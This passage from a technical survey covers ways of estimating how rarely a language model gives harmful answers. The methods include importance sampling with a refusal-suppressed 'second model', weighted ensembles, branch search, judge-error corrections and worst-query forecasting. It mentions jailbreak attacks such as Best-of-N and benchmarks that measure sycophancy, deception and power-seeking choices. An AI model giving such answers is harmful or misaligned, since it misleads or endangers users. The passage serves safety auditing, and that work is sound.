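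The estimate is right on average if the second model can produce every harmful answer that the audited model can. Its precision depends on two things. Let G be the second model's own harm probability, and let V be the variance of the harmful answers' weights divided by the square of their mean. A formula from Yang and colleagues then becomes

(relative standard error)² = (1 − G + V) / (n × G).

In the example, G is 0.5 and V is zero, so 100 answers give a relative error of 10%, while plain sampling needs a million answers for the same error. In practice the savings are much smaller because the weights vary. Each weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the models compound. If the logarithm of each ratio varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, V would be about 6 for 200-token answers and about 500 million for 2,000-token ones. The total is therefore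 hard to measure for long answers and chains of reasoning.

Angell and colleagues make the second model by changing the audited model's internal activations, the numbers its layers pass along, so that it refuses less often. A stronger change produces more harmful answers, but also more answers that the audited model would almost never write, which makes the weights less even. Two other settings keep the models close together. One blends some of the audited model's next-token probabilities into the second model's, so that every answer remains possible. The other switches back to the audited model after a set number of tokens. Every ratio is 1 after the switch, so only the opening of the answer affects its weight.

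The ideal second model would write only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the audited model does, but building it would require already knowing the harm probability. Angell and colleagues approximate it by drawing answers under random combinations of settings, reweighting the harmful ones, and choosing the combination that makes those answers most likely. They did this with 10% of the StrongREJECT queries and used the chosen combination for the full set.

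Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but used only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. For StrongREJECT, they compared estimates from 1,000 answers per query with plain counts from 10,000, and the two agreed for most queries on all five models. In a second test, on harmless but leading questions, they measured how often two models flattered the user or made up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

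These tests are weakest for queries that rarely produce harmful answers, where the method matters most. The comparison on StrongREJECT leaves out queries with no harmful answer in 10,000, so the smallest reference value is 1 in 10,000. A query with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 is included only if a harmful answer appears by chance, and its reference value is then at least ten times too high. Angell and colleagues also report estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², for one query to Phi-4, and simply counting harmful answers could not confirm an estimate that small.

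Importance sampling does not correct a judge's false alarms. If half of the second model's answers are harmful, the harmless half have an average weight of about 2. One harmless answer of that weight mislabelled as harmful in a sample of 1,000 adds 0.002 to the estimate, which is 20 times the true harm probability in the example.

### When the second model misses some of the harm

Suppose the audited model gives each of two pieces of harmful advice, X and Y, with probability 0.00005, so the harm probability is 0.0001. The second model gives X half the time but Y only once in 100,000 answers. Answers with X have a weight of 0.0001, and answers with Y have a weight of 5.

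An auditor who draws 1,000 answers from this second model will see no Y in 99% of audits and will then estimate about 0.00005, half the true value. In the other 1%, a single Y adds 5/1,000, making the estimate about 50 times too high. The estimates average out to the true value, but hardly any single audit gets it right. Reaching a relative error of 10% would take about 2.5 million answers, more than plain sampling needs.

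A typical sample shows no sign of the problem, because all the harmful answers in it have the same weight. Auditors often check importance sampling with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would be as informative as the weighted ones. Here the check would look perfect 99% of the time. Yang and colleagues warn that observed weights cannot prove that the second model covers the harm nobody has observed.

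Yang and colleagues train the second model's weights with a reward for progress towards the rare event and a penalty for moving away from the original model. When they made the penalty too weak, the second model produced the event in only a few easy ways, and the estimates were far too low. The reward can be broader than the event. If the event is an agent gaining elevated permissions and then deleting data, for example, the reward could be given for any delete command. Attempts without the permissions would waste samples, but a reward that missed some ways of deleting data would be worse, because the samples could leave out part of the harm.

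They tested this on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For tokens that appeared in fewer than one in 10 million outputs, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation for training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the typical estimate was within a factor of about 16 of the truth in 95% of repeated runs. That is imprecise but enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million.

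Most of these events were the appearance of one chosen token in an output of up to 50 tokens, which is much simpler than harm as a judge would define it. Yang and colleagues chose such events because they could calculate the true probability another way. For each ordinary sample, they added up the token's probability at every step until its first appearance, then averaged the totals. Every sample contributes to the average, even if the token never appears in any of them. An auditor whose judge checks for a single-token keyword could use this calculation directly, without a second model.

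### Sampling without a second model

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, draw every token from the audited model and save computation by choosing which partial answers to continue. Suppose an auditor starts 100 answers, each representing 0.01 of the probability. After a few tokens, 98 look like refusals and two don't. The auditor continues 50 copies from each group. Each copy from the refusal group now represents 0.98/50, or 0.0196, and each copy from the other group represents 0.02/50, or 0.0004. If five copies from the second group and none from the first end in harmful answers, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.002.

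The estimate is right on average however the auditor forms the groups, because regrouping never changes a group's total probability. Poor groups only make it less precise. The 50 copies in the second group come from two openings, so they are less informative than 50 independent answers. Early in an answer, when the text reveals little, Liu and colleagues base the groups on the model's internal activations. Later, they use the judge's score of the text so far.

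They compared their method with Angell and colleagues' on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples per run. Each estimate in the table is the average of five runs.

| Category of request | Harmful share in 10,000 plain samples | Harmful share of the second model's answers | Estimate by importance sampling | Estimate by weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.34% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
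| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 1.88% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.39% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

The weighted ensemble came closer in all three categories, but the third column shows that the second model was poorly suited to importance sampling, since in two categories it gave harmful answers less often than the model under audit. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how importance sampling performs with a well-chosen second model. Harm at these rates also isn't very rare. Five plain runs of the same size would have had relative standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%, so plain sampling would probably have done about as well as the weighted ensemble, or better.

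A test with rarer harm used a tiny story-writing model and a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 samples. With 14,336 samples per run, the best versions of the weighted ensemble, picked from a larger set, were about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Importance sampling was about 0.6 times as efficient as plain sampling because its estimates varied so much between runs. But it gave an estimate above zero in 89% of runs, while plain sampling would do so in only about 16%.

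The weighted ensemble has its clearest advantage when the definition of harm changes after sampling. In another test with the tiny model, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score at which an answer counted as harmful, which raised the true rate from 0.000044 to 0.00029, and then relabelled their existing samples. The importance-sampling estimate was 58% too low because its second model had concentrated on the narrower definition. The versions of the weighted ensemble were off by 1% to 14%. Plain samples can also be relabelled safely, so an auditor who expects a dispute over the definition has a reason to keep some.

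### Adding up branches

An auditor can also search the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and add up their probabilities. Nazeri and colleagues start from the empty answer and repeatedly extend the highest-ranked partial answer with its most likely next tokens. A partial answer ranks higher if the model is more likely to write it and the model's activations resemble those for known harmful answers. When the judge labels a partial answer harmful, the search adds its probability to the total and stops extending it.

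The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the harm probability, so it needs no confidence level. The branches don't overlap, so no answer is counted twice, and a search that misses harmful branches can only make the total too small. More computation can raise the bound but never lower it. The guarantee requires that a harmful opening stay harmful whatever follows. A keyword rule always meets this condition, but a judge of whole answers may not, since a model can start to comply and then recover.

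In one experiment, they asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of a dangerous substance and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three listed chemicals. Each method could generate 1,000 tokens in total, and the model chose from its ten most likely tokens at each step. The token limit allowed only about 70 to 95 plain samples at each temperature, and none was harmful.

| Temperature | Guaranteed lower bound from the search | Upper end of the 95% interval from plain sampling |
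|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.038 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.042 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.047 |
| 0.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.049 |
| 1.0 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.052 |

Temperature has such a large effect because it acts on every token. At temperature 0.2, the software raises each token probability to the fifth power before rescaling. A token that was a thousandth as likely as the top token becomes 10⁻¹⁵ times as likely as the top token, and a harmful answer may need several such tokens. A higher temperature also spreads the probability over more branches, so a search of fixed size collects a smaller share of it. The small fall between 0.8 and 1.0 therefore doesn't mean that harm became rarer.

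None of these lower bounds is evidence that the model is safe. At temperature 1, the harm probability could be anywhere from 4 in 10 million to about 5%, and a model that gave harmful answers 3% of the time, spread across thousands of wordings, could easily produce the same tiny bound. A low bound can come from a safe model, a short search or a search poorly directed toward harmful answers, but a high bound proves that the harm probability is at least that high. Scoring a single reference answer is the smallest version of this search, and it also gives a lower bound, though usually a smaller one.

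Kapoor and colleagues build their tree from the most likely branches instead of the most suspicious ones. At each step they keep the most probable tokens until these cover a share α of the probability, up to a maximum number of branches. If the tokens reach α within that maximum at every step, the tree covers at least α^L of the probability after L tokens. They set α to 0.99, the maximum to two branches and L to eight tokens. The tree therefore has at most 256 endpoints, and the guarantee is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. The guarantee fails if the top two tokens cover less than 99% at any step. If they covered only 70% at every step, the tree would contain about 6% of the probability.

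Even the full 92% is not enough to measure rare harm. If a model starts with "Sorry" 99.5% of the time, that token alone passes the threshold and the tree drops every other opening. The measured probability of harm could then be zero when the true probability is as high as 0.5%. The tree is better suited to finding harm that is common but missed by greedy decoding because the greedy answer is a refusal.

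If the judge labelled complete answers, the uncovered probability could also give an upper bound, because the probability of harm can't exceed the harmful total plus the probability outside the tree. But to show this way that harm is rarer than 1 in 10,000, an auditor would have to cover 99.99% of the probability, which is realistic only for a model that gives a few fixed refusals.

### When only the text comes back

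Many auditors test a product through an interface that returns text without token probabilities, so they can't calculate importance weights or add up branches. Liu and colleagues' method can work without activations by grouping partial answers by the judge's score alone, but it still needs an interface that can continue a partial answer. In the Llama test, this simpler version was off by 32%, 46% and 61% in the three categories.

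Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, found a way to measure one kind of rare event with text alone. They looked for prompts that make a model write at enormous length or repeat itself endlessly. Each prompt comes from 200 random numbers, which a fixed mapping converts into tokens from the vocabulary of a small separate model. The prompts therefore have a known distribution, but they are 40-token strings that few users would type.

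The method reaches the rare event in stages. It starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest responses. It then makes small random changes to those prompts, accepting a change only if the new response is at least as long as the shortest of those 100 responses. Once it has 1,000 prompts again, it keeps the 100 with the longest responses and repeats the process. Each stage multiplies the estimated probability by one tenth.

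For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cut-offs rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. In the final set, about a third of the prompts drew responses of at least 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was 0.1³ × 0.335, or 0.000335. The estimate took 3,700 calls. Plain sampling would have found about one such response in that many calls. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 0.013 after 1,900 calls.

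In four settings where Eshra and colleagues also used plain sampling, the average of five runs of their method fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They don't claim that their estimates are accurate for rarer events. The estimates also depend heavily on the artificial prompts. Changing the small model behind the mapping changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude.

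Applying this method to harmful answers would be difficult. Response length rises gradually, so there is always a longest tenth to keep, but most judges give every refusal the same score, so the method has no basis for selection until the first harmful answer appears. The method also searches over prompts, while the harm probability of one query concerns different answers to the same prompt. For a single query and an interface that returns only complete answers, plain sampling is the only one of these methods that works.

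### Matching the method to the access and the rate

| What the auditor can use | Method | Where researchers have checked it | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Plain sampling | Any rate, at about 100/H answers for a 10% error | Estimate with an interval |
| Text only, artificial prompts | Staged search (Eshra and colleagues) | Four settings, for over-long or repetitive output | Probability over prompts |
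| Continuation of partial answers, ideally with activations | Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | 0.25% to 4% for harmful requests, about 1 in 80,000 for toxic stories | Estimate |
| Model weights | Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Down to about 1 in 10,000 | Estimate |
| Model weights | Importance sampling (Yang and colleagues) | Down to one in a billion, for chosen tokens | Estimate |
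| Token probabilities, ideally with activations | Branch search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Valid at any rate | Lower bound |

When the probability of a harmful answer is above about 1 in 1,000, the objection that measuring it takes too many samples is weak. Plain sampling gives a 10% error with at most 100,000 answers per query, or a 30% error with about 11,000, and it works with any kind of access. Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, an auditor with the weights can use importance sampling, preferably checking it against plain samples on a few queries. An outsider can still get an upper bound for a small number of queries.

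For harm rarer than 1 in 10,000, the objection is mostly right for now. These studies checked their estimates at such low rates on toxic stories from a tiny model and on simple events such as chosen tokens, but not on harmful answers from a modern chat model. The auditor can still report a range, using a branch search for the lower end and plain sampling for the upper. If 30,000 sampled answers were all harmless and the search found harmful answers with a total probability of 10⁻⁷, the harm probability would lie between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴, with 95% confidence in the upper end. A fixed-answer score would give only a lower end, and probably a much smaller one.

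## Who decides which answers count as harmful

The harm probability depends on the judge's rule as well as on the model. In the toy model, counting every answer that names X gives 0.026, and counting every answer that names X or Y gives 0.040. Counting everything except "Sorry" gives 0.050, because "Use caution" and "Try rest" also count. One argument for fixed-answer scores is that the sequence probability of "Use X" is 0.020 under all three rules, because scoring a fixed answer doesn't involve a judge.

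Nazeri and colleagues allow the judge in their branch search to be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Their guaranteed lower bound holds for harm as that judge defines it, so a different judge could give a different bound for the same model.

### Four kinds of rule and their mistakes

| Rule | An answer it can wrongly count | An answer it can wrongly leave out |
|---|---|---|
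| Keyword list | A refusal that names the ingredient | Advice that uses another name for the ingredient |
| Entailment with a reference answer | Advice that the answer takes back after the comparison cuts off | The same advice at a very different length |
| Trained classifier with a cut-off | A response with no words in it | Partial instructions that score just below the cut-off |
| Language-model judge | A safe answer in an unusual style | A harmful answer that the judge refuses to assess |

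Several of these mistakes have happened in practice. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreaking study whose trained classifier flagged responses containing only a marker for an unknown word or the end of the text. In another study, a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often labelled a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful. The human-rights benchmark *UDHRBench* (2026) used the model Fanar as one of its judges, and Fanar's safety filter disproportionately blocked it from assessing misaligned answers. The judge used by Angell and colleagues has a cut-off of 0.75, so an answer that scores 0.5, the midpoint of its scale, does not count as harmful.

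An auditor who wants a meaning probability needs a rule for when two answers mean the same thing, and standard tools are poor at this. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* tested several of them on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. Entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed in length, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital. Sentence encoders, which compare texts as lists of numbers, made the opposite mistake, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs in which the researchers had changed the key fact in one answer so that it contradicted the other.

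The auditor needs to group answers by factual equivalence, so that answers count as the same when they give the same fact in reply to the question. Similarity is a poor substitute because a sentence recommending X looks much like the same sentence recommending Y. In the toy model, separating "Try X" from "Use X" would lower the meaning probability from 0.026 to 0.020, and adding "Use Y" to the original group would raise it to 0.038.

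The researchers trained an encoder that reads the question along with each answer, and it improved uncertainty estimates in 120 of 126 settings. For training pairs, they had a language model label sampled answers as correct or incorrect against a reference text, and treated any two correct answers to a question as equivalent. Open-ended harmful advice usually has no reference text, so an auditor training a similar encoder would first have to decide which pieces of advice count as equivalent.

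### How far judges agree with people

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in fine-tuned models. They checked its two judges against labels from one person. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly and about 0 when they match no more often than they would by chance.

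| Behaviour | Llama-3.1-70B and the person | GPT-4.1-mini and the person |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Sycophancy | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Deception | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Dangerous content | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Abusive or toxic content | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.60 |

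Agreement is lowest on weapons-related answers, where a mistake could matter most. But each figure comes from only about 22 answers, and the intervals for the two weapons figures run from just below zero to above 0.6. The labelled set also contains extra refusals, borderline answers and answers on which earlier judges disagreed. The judges are fairly old models, and a current one might do better, but the scoring method needs the judge's token probabilities, and OpenAI's newer models return too few or none.

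The two judges agreed with each other more than with the person. Their average kappa with each other was 0.80, and it was above 0.88 for abusive content, where neither judge had a kappa above 0.59 with the person. Part of this gap comes from the harder answers in the labelled set. But two judges can also make the same mistake, so an auditor can't substitute their agreement for human labels.

In EMERGE, both judges ranked the eight models in the same order. Domingues and colleagues tried 15 combinations of cut-offs for misalignment and coherence, and no model moved by more than one place. But many of these models differ greatly, and the benchmark doesn't test whether judges can rank models that misbehave once in 10,000 answers.

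In EMERGE, Domingues and colleagues also address coarse scores like those of Nadaf's judge by averaging all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If a judge gives 20 a probability of 0.6 and 40 a probability of 0.4, a single sampled score falls below a cut-off of 30 only 60% of the time, while the average is always 28. Averaging makes the label more stable, but it doesn't correct errors in the judge's interpretation of the answer.

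The rule must also cover which answers count in the denominator. EMERGE excludes incoherent answers for every behaviour, and it also excludes refusals for hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination. Suppose 40 of 1,000 answers are misaligned, 600 are refusals and the rest are harmless. The misaligned share is 4% with refusals included and 10% without them, and only the 4% estimates the probability that the next answer will be misaligned.

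Judges can also disagree because they apply different definitions of harm. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) ran seven safety judges on the same data and found that their overall agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.23. Kappa was only 0.033 between StrongREJECT's judge, which scores how far a model complied with a request, and a judge based on Claude. The study concludes that judges of compliance differ systematically from classifiers that look for listed categories of harm, so averaging their labels would mix two definitions.

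These definitions give different results when a request only looks harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A judge of compliance would count a helpful reply as a successful attack, although the reply would not violate any reasonable reading of the providers' policies. Of the set's ten requests about political activities, they found only one where answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Whoever writes the requests therefore partly decides what counts as harmful.

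### When false alarms outnumber the harm

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. In a million answers, the judge flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The audit reports a rate of about 0.0011, eleven times the true rate, and only about one in twelve flagged answers is harmful.

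Write R for the share of answers the judge flags, a for the share of harmful answers it catches, and b for the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. Then

R = a × H + b × (1 − H).

For a judge with these error rates, R is too high when H is below about 1%. Above that, R is too low because the harmful answers the judge misses outnumber the harmless ones it flags.

Solving for H gives the correction:

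H = (R − b) / (a − b).

With the numbers above, the formula gives (0.00109 − 0.001) / 0.899 = 0.0001, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The auditor estimates a and b from a calibration set, a set of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. The proportion of harmful answers can differ between the calibration set and the audit, as long as the judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both.

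When b is larger than H, the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in b can make the result badly wrong. Suppose people label 10,000 harmless answers to measure b. They should find about ten false alarms, but they could easily find seven or thirteen. Seven would give a corrected rate of 0.00043, more than four times the true rate, while thirteen would give −0.00023, which the auditor would have to report as zero.

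More labels help, but people would have to label an impractical number of harmless answers, about 12 million, to bring the error from b down to 10% of H. They could estimate H equally well without a judge by labelling a million ordinary answers. Even if judging costs nothing, the correction saves human labels only when b is below roughly a² × H, or about 0.00008 here. Lee and colleagues tested much more common outcomes. In their simulations, where the judge wrongly accepted 30% of incorrect answers, 200 calibration labels were enough for the 95% intervals to contain the true value about 95% of the time.

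An auditor who only needs a pass or fail can adjust the limit instead. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit L on the true rate into a limit on the judged rate, b + (a − b) × L. For this judge, a limit of 1 in 1,000 becomes 0.0019, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 becomes 0.00109. Even a perfectly safe model would have a judged rate of 0.001, so the auditor would again need to know b very precisely.

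It takes less work to have people read only the flagged answers. In the example, they would read about 1,090 answers and find the 90 harmful ones. Dividing 90 by the catch rate of 0.9 gives 100 in a million. The false-alarm rate no longer affects the estimate, but it determines how much people have to read. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), which describes 21 automated judges in an educational product, reports that a false-alarm rate as low as 1% overwhelmed the analysts once real failures became rare. At that rate, a million harmless answers would produce 10,000 flags.

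The auditor still has to estimate the judge's catch rate, which is hard to do accurately from a sample with very few harmful answers. Harmful answers from the second model used in importance sampling could help, if the judge catches them as often as it catches the audited model's.

Even without human review, the judged rate sets an upper limit on H. Since a × H can't exceed R, H is at most R/a, or about 0.0012 in the example. This shows that harm is rarer than 1 in 500, but not that it is rarer than 1 in 1,000.

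False-alarm rates can also be far below 1 in 1,000. Angell and colleagues' judge flagged none of Olmo-3-7B's 10,000 answers to each of 82.1% of the queries. If the false alarms were spread evenly over the queries, their rate can't have been much above 2 in 100,000, because otherwise more queries would have had at least one flag. But refusals are probably easy to label, and the same judge could make many more mistakes on a model that discusses a dangerous subject at length before declining to help.

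### Comparing rates across models and judges

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

One study fails the condition of conceptual coherence. It reported success rates of 0.89 for its new attack and 0.31 for an older one. The new attack drew 392 answers per request and selected the one that looked most harmful, while the older attack drew only one. If each draw had a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, 392 draws would produce at least one about 98% of the time. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the new attack is better.

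A comparison of two models can be invalid even when both answer the same requests and the same judge labels the answers. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both models have a true attack success rate of 0.5, and the judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly. But the reported rates average 0.46 for one model and 0.60 for the other. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% and flags 30% for the second. Because equal overall accuracy doesn't prevent this problem, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each model and attack.

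When harm is rare, even a small difference in the judge's false-alarm rates can make one of two equally harmful models look much more dangerous. If both models have a harm probability of 0.0001 and the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers from each, a false-alarm rate of 0.001 for one and 0.002 for the other would make the second look almost twice as dangerous as the first.

Using a different judge for each model adds another source of error. In *UDHRBench*, three judges (Grok, Gemini and Fanar) missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers, while ChatGPT did the reverse. A model judged by ChatGPT could therefore look worse than an identical model judged by Gemini.

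Correcting the rates can make a comparison worse if the auditor measures the judge's errors on one model and applies them to another. Fiedler (2026) studied this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using judges that marked answers to exam questions. The study measured each judge's quality as J, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate (a − b). On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Applying the same error rates to both models produced a confident estimate of the difference between them, but in the wrong direction.

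Fiedler recommends checking J for each model before trusting a corrected rate. When harm is rare, a high J isn't enough, and the auditor also has to compare the false-alarm rate with the rate of harm. The judge in the earlier example has a J of 0.899, far better than any in Fiedler's biology test, and still overstates the harm elevenfold.

Attacks that make many attempts are especially likely to produce false alarms. If a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, an attacker who tries 1,000 times will get at least one apparent success 63% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in real tests of Best-of-N, an attack that keeps trying random variations of a request. It checked judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that they did only slightly better than a coin flip on average and substantially overstated how often attacks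 succeeded.

### Fixed answers need a judge too

These problems strengthen the case for fixed-answer scores, which avoid false alarms during the test. The auditor can also ask several experts to read the reference answer, can publish it where that is safe, and can settle any dispute before testing begins.

The auditor still has to judge which answers are harmful, and does so when choosing the reference answer. Nadaf's margin compares misaligned and aligned answers that a judge had already labelled. EMERGE's software includes three scoring modes that need no judge, though Domingues and colleagues didn't use them for their results. One compares the average log-probabilities of an aligned and a misaligned answer, but someone still has to decide which is which, and a wrong label would affect every later score.

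Choosing one reference answer also means treating every other answer as harmless. The sequence probability is therefore what an auditor would get from a judge that flags only that answer. Such a judge's catch rate is the reference answer's share of the harm, which was 49% for model A in the earlier comparison and 0.2% for model B. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing models when a judge's catch rate differs between them, as it does here. Correcting for the difference requires estimating how much harm the other answers carry, which again takes a judge. For a leaked password, the share is 100% and a simple text match can serve as the judge.

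## From one query to a deployment

Even with a perfect judge and unlimited samples, a harm probability describes one query under one set of decoding settings. The number of harmful answers a released model gives also depends on which queries users send, how many they send, how often they retry and which settings the product uses. The damage depends on how bad each answer is and whether anyone acts on it. A defender of fixed-answer scores can object that a precise harm probability is wasted effort, because uncertainty about future queries could be much larger than the error in any single estimate.

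### Adding up over many queries

Suppose users send n queries with harm probabilities H₁, H₂, …, H_n, and the model answers each of them once, independently. Three quantities summarize the outcome:

- The expected number of harmful answers is N = H₁ + H₂ + … + H_n.
- The aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer, is A = 1 − (1 − H₁) × (1 − H₂) × … × (1 − H_n).
- The worst-query risk is W, the largest of H₁, H₂, …, H_n.

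If each of a million queries has a harm probability of one in a million, N is 1 and A is about 63%. There is a 37% chance of no harmful answer and a 26% chance of two or more. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues treat N and A as equal in this example, but that approximation is accurate only when N is well below 1. If N is 0.01, for instance, A is 0.00995.

When N is large, the aggregate risk stops being informative because it is nearly the same for 10 expected harmful answers (99.995%) as for 1,000 (practically 100%). It is most useful for harms where a single case would be a catastrophe.

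The same expected number can also come from very different deployments:

| A million queries | Expected harmful answers | Aggregate risk | Worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at one in a million | 1 | 63% | 0.000001 |
| Two at 0.5, the rest at zero | 1 | 75% | 0.5 |
| One at 1, the rest at zero | 1 | 100% | 1 |

A developer could remove all the harm in the last two rows by finding and fixing one or two queries, but the first row has no bad query to find.

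Each retry adds another query to the count. When the retry is in the same conversation, the earlier refusal becomes part of the input, which can raise or lower the probability of a harmful answer.

The mix of queries can matter more than anything else. Suppose one query in 10,000 asks for something dangerous and has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, while every other query has a chance of one in 100 million. The average probability of harm is then about one in a million. A benchmark of only the dangerous requests would give a rate of 1%, about 10,000 times the rate in real traffic. If the dangerous share of traffic doubled, the expected number of harmful answers would almost double, even with no change to the model.

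### Forecasting the worst queries

Developers can test thousands of queries before a release, but users may send billions. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast the worst-query risk of a large set of queries from a much smaller evaluation set. It assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, and it has five steps:

1. Estimate the probability p of the target behaviour for each of m evaluation queries.
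2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A probability of 10⁻⁶ becomes −2.63, 0.01 becomes −1.53 and 0.5 becomes 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores and match each with the share of queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, the top score goes with 1/1,000 and the next with 2/1,000.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: log(share) = a × ψ + b.
5. Set the share to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert this score back to a probability, exp(−exp(−ψ)).

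The result is the probability that about one query in n should exceed, and it serves as the forecast of the worst-query risk. (The paper's printed formula for step 5 has the opposite sign for b.)

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the threshold probability by the same factor. Suppose 1% of queries have a probability above 10⁻⁶ and 0.1% have one above 10⁻⁵. The exponent goes from −6 to −5, so the factor is 5/6. Going from 1,000 queries to 100,000 takes two more tenfold increases, so the forecast exponent is −5 × 5/6 × 5/6, or −3.47, and the worst query should have a probability of about 0.0003.

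The line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or small observations. The maxima of samples from many distributions approach one of three standard forms, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, whose tail produces this line. They justify this choice by analogy with the way a model's errors shrink as training continues, so the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

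The forecast of aggregate risk comes from a simulated deployment. The simulation draws n probabilities at random, the ordinary ones from the evaluation set and the most extreme ones from the fitted line, and puts them into the formula for A.

The next table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors. For fixed text, the simpler forecast fits a bell curve to all the scores. For sampled answers, it uses the highest probability in the evaluation set.

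| Forecast | Probability behind it | Error | Error of the simpler forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | One exact sentence | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a threshold | One keyword in a fixed sentence | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Aggregate risk | One exact sentence | 20 times | 300 times |
| Worst-query risk | Sampled answers with the keyword | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| Share of queries above a threshold | Sampled answers with the keyword | 6 times | No forecast |

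The forecasts for exact sentences are usually off by much less than a factor of 50, but some are off by far more. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

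Part of the reason forecasts from sampled answers look far more accurate is the set-up. With 100 answers per query, the smallest estimated probability above zero is 0.01, which leaves little room for an error of several orders of magnitude. These forecasts also extended to only 10,000 queries, compared with 90,000 for exact sentences. The average absolute error in probability was 0.172 according to the main text and 0.12 according to the appendix. When no evaluation query had a probability above 0.5 but a later one did, the method predicted this 75% of the time, a figure that doesn't count false warnings.

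The table's errors for aggregate risk apply only to forecasts about an exact sentence, which give the probability that at least one user will receive that sentence word for word. Even a perfect forecast of this kind would be only a lower bound on the chance of harm. Suppose the sentence accounts for 0.2% of the probability of a harmful answer on every query, as the reference answer did for model B in the earlier comparison. An aggregate risk of 1% for the sentence would then mean an aggregate risk of about 99% for harmful answers of any kind.

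Jones and colleagues also tested how a product's system prompt affects a model. They had Claude write 100,000 system prompts, and they forecast the highest probability, under any of these prompts, that the model would choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned option on a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05, but it was 0.14 when no evaluated prompt had pushed the probability above 0.5. They caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect open-ended behaviour, and Jaipersaud and Creager's results on labels and actions support this.

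In all these tests, the "deployment" queries came from the same generator as the evaluation queries. Real users can change tactics when a model refuses, and Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts. A forecast that is accurate for another 90,000 queries of the same kind could fail as soon as a new jailbreak circulates.

### When all the chance is in the input

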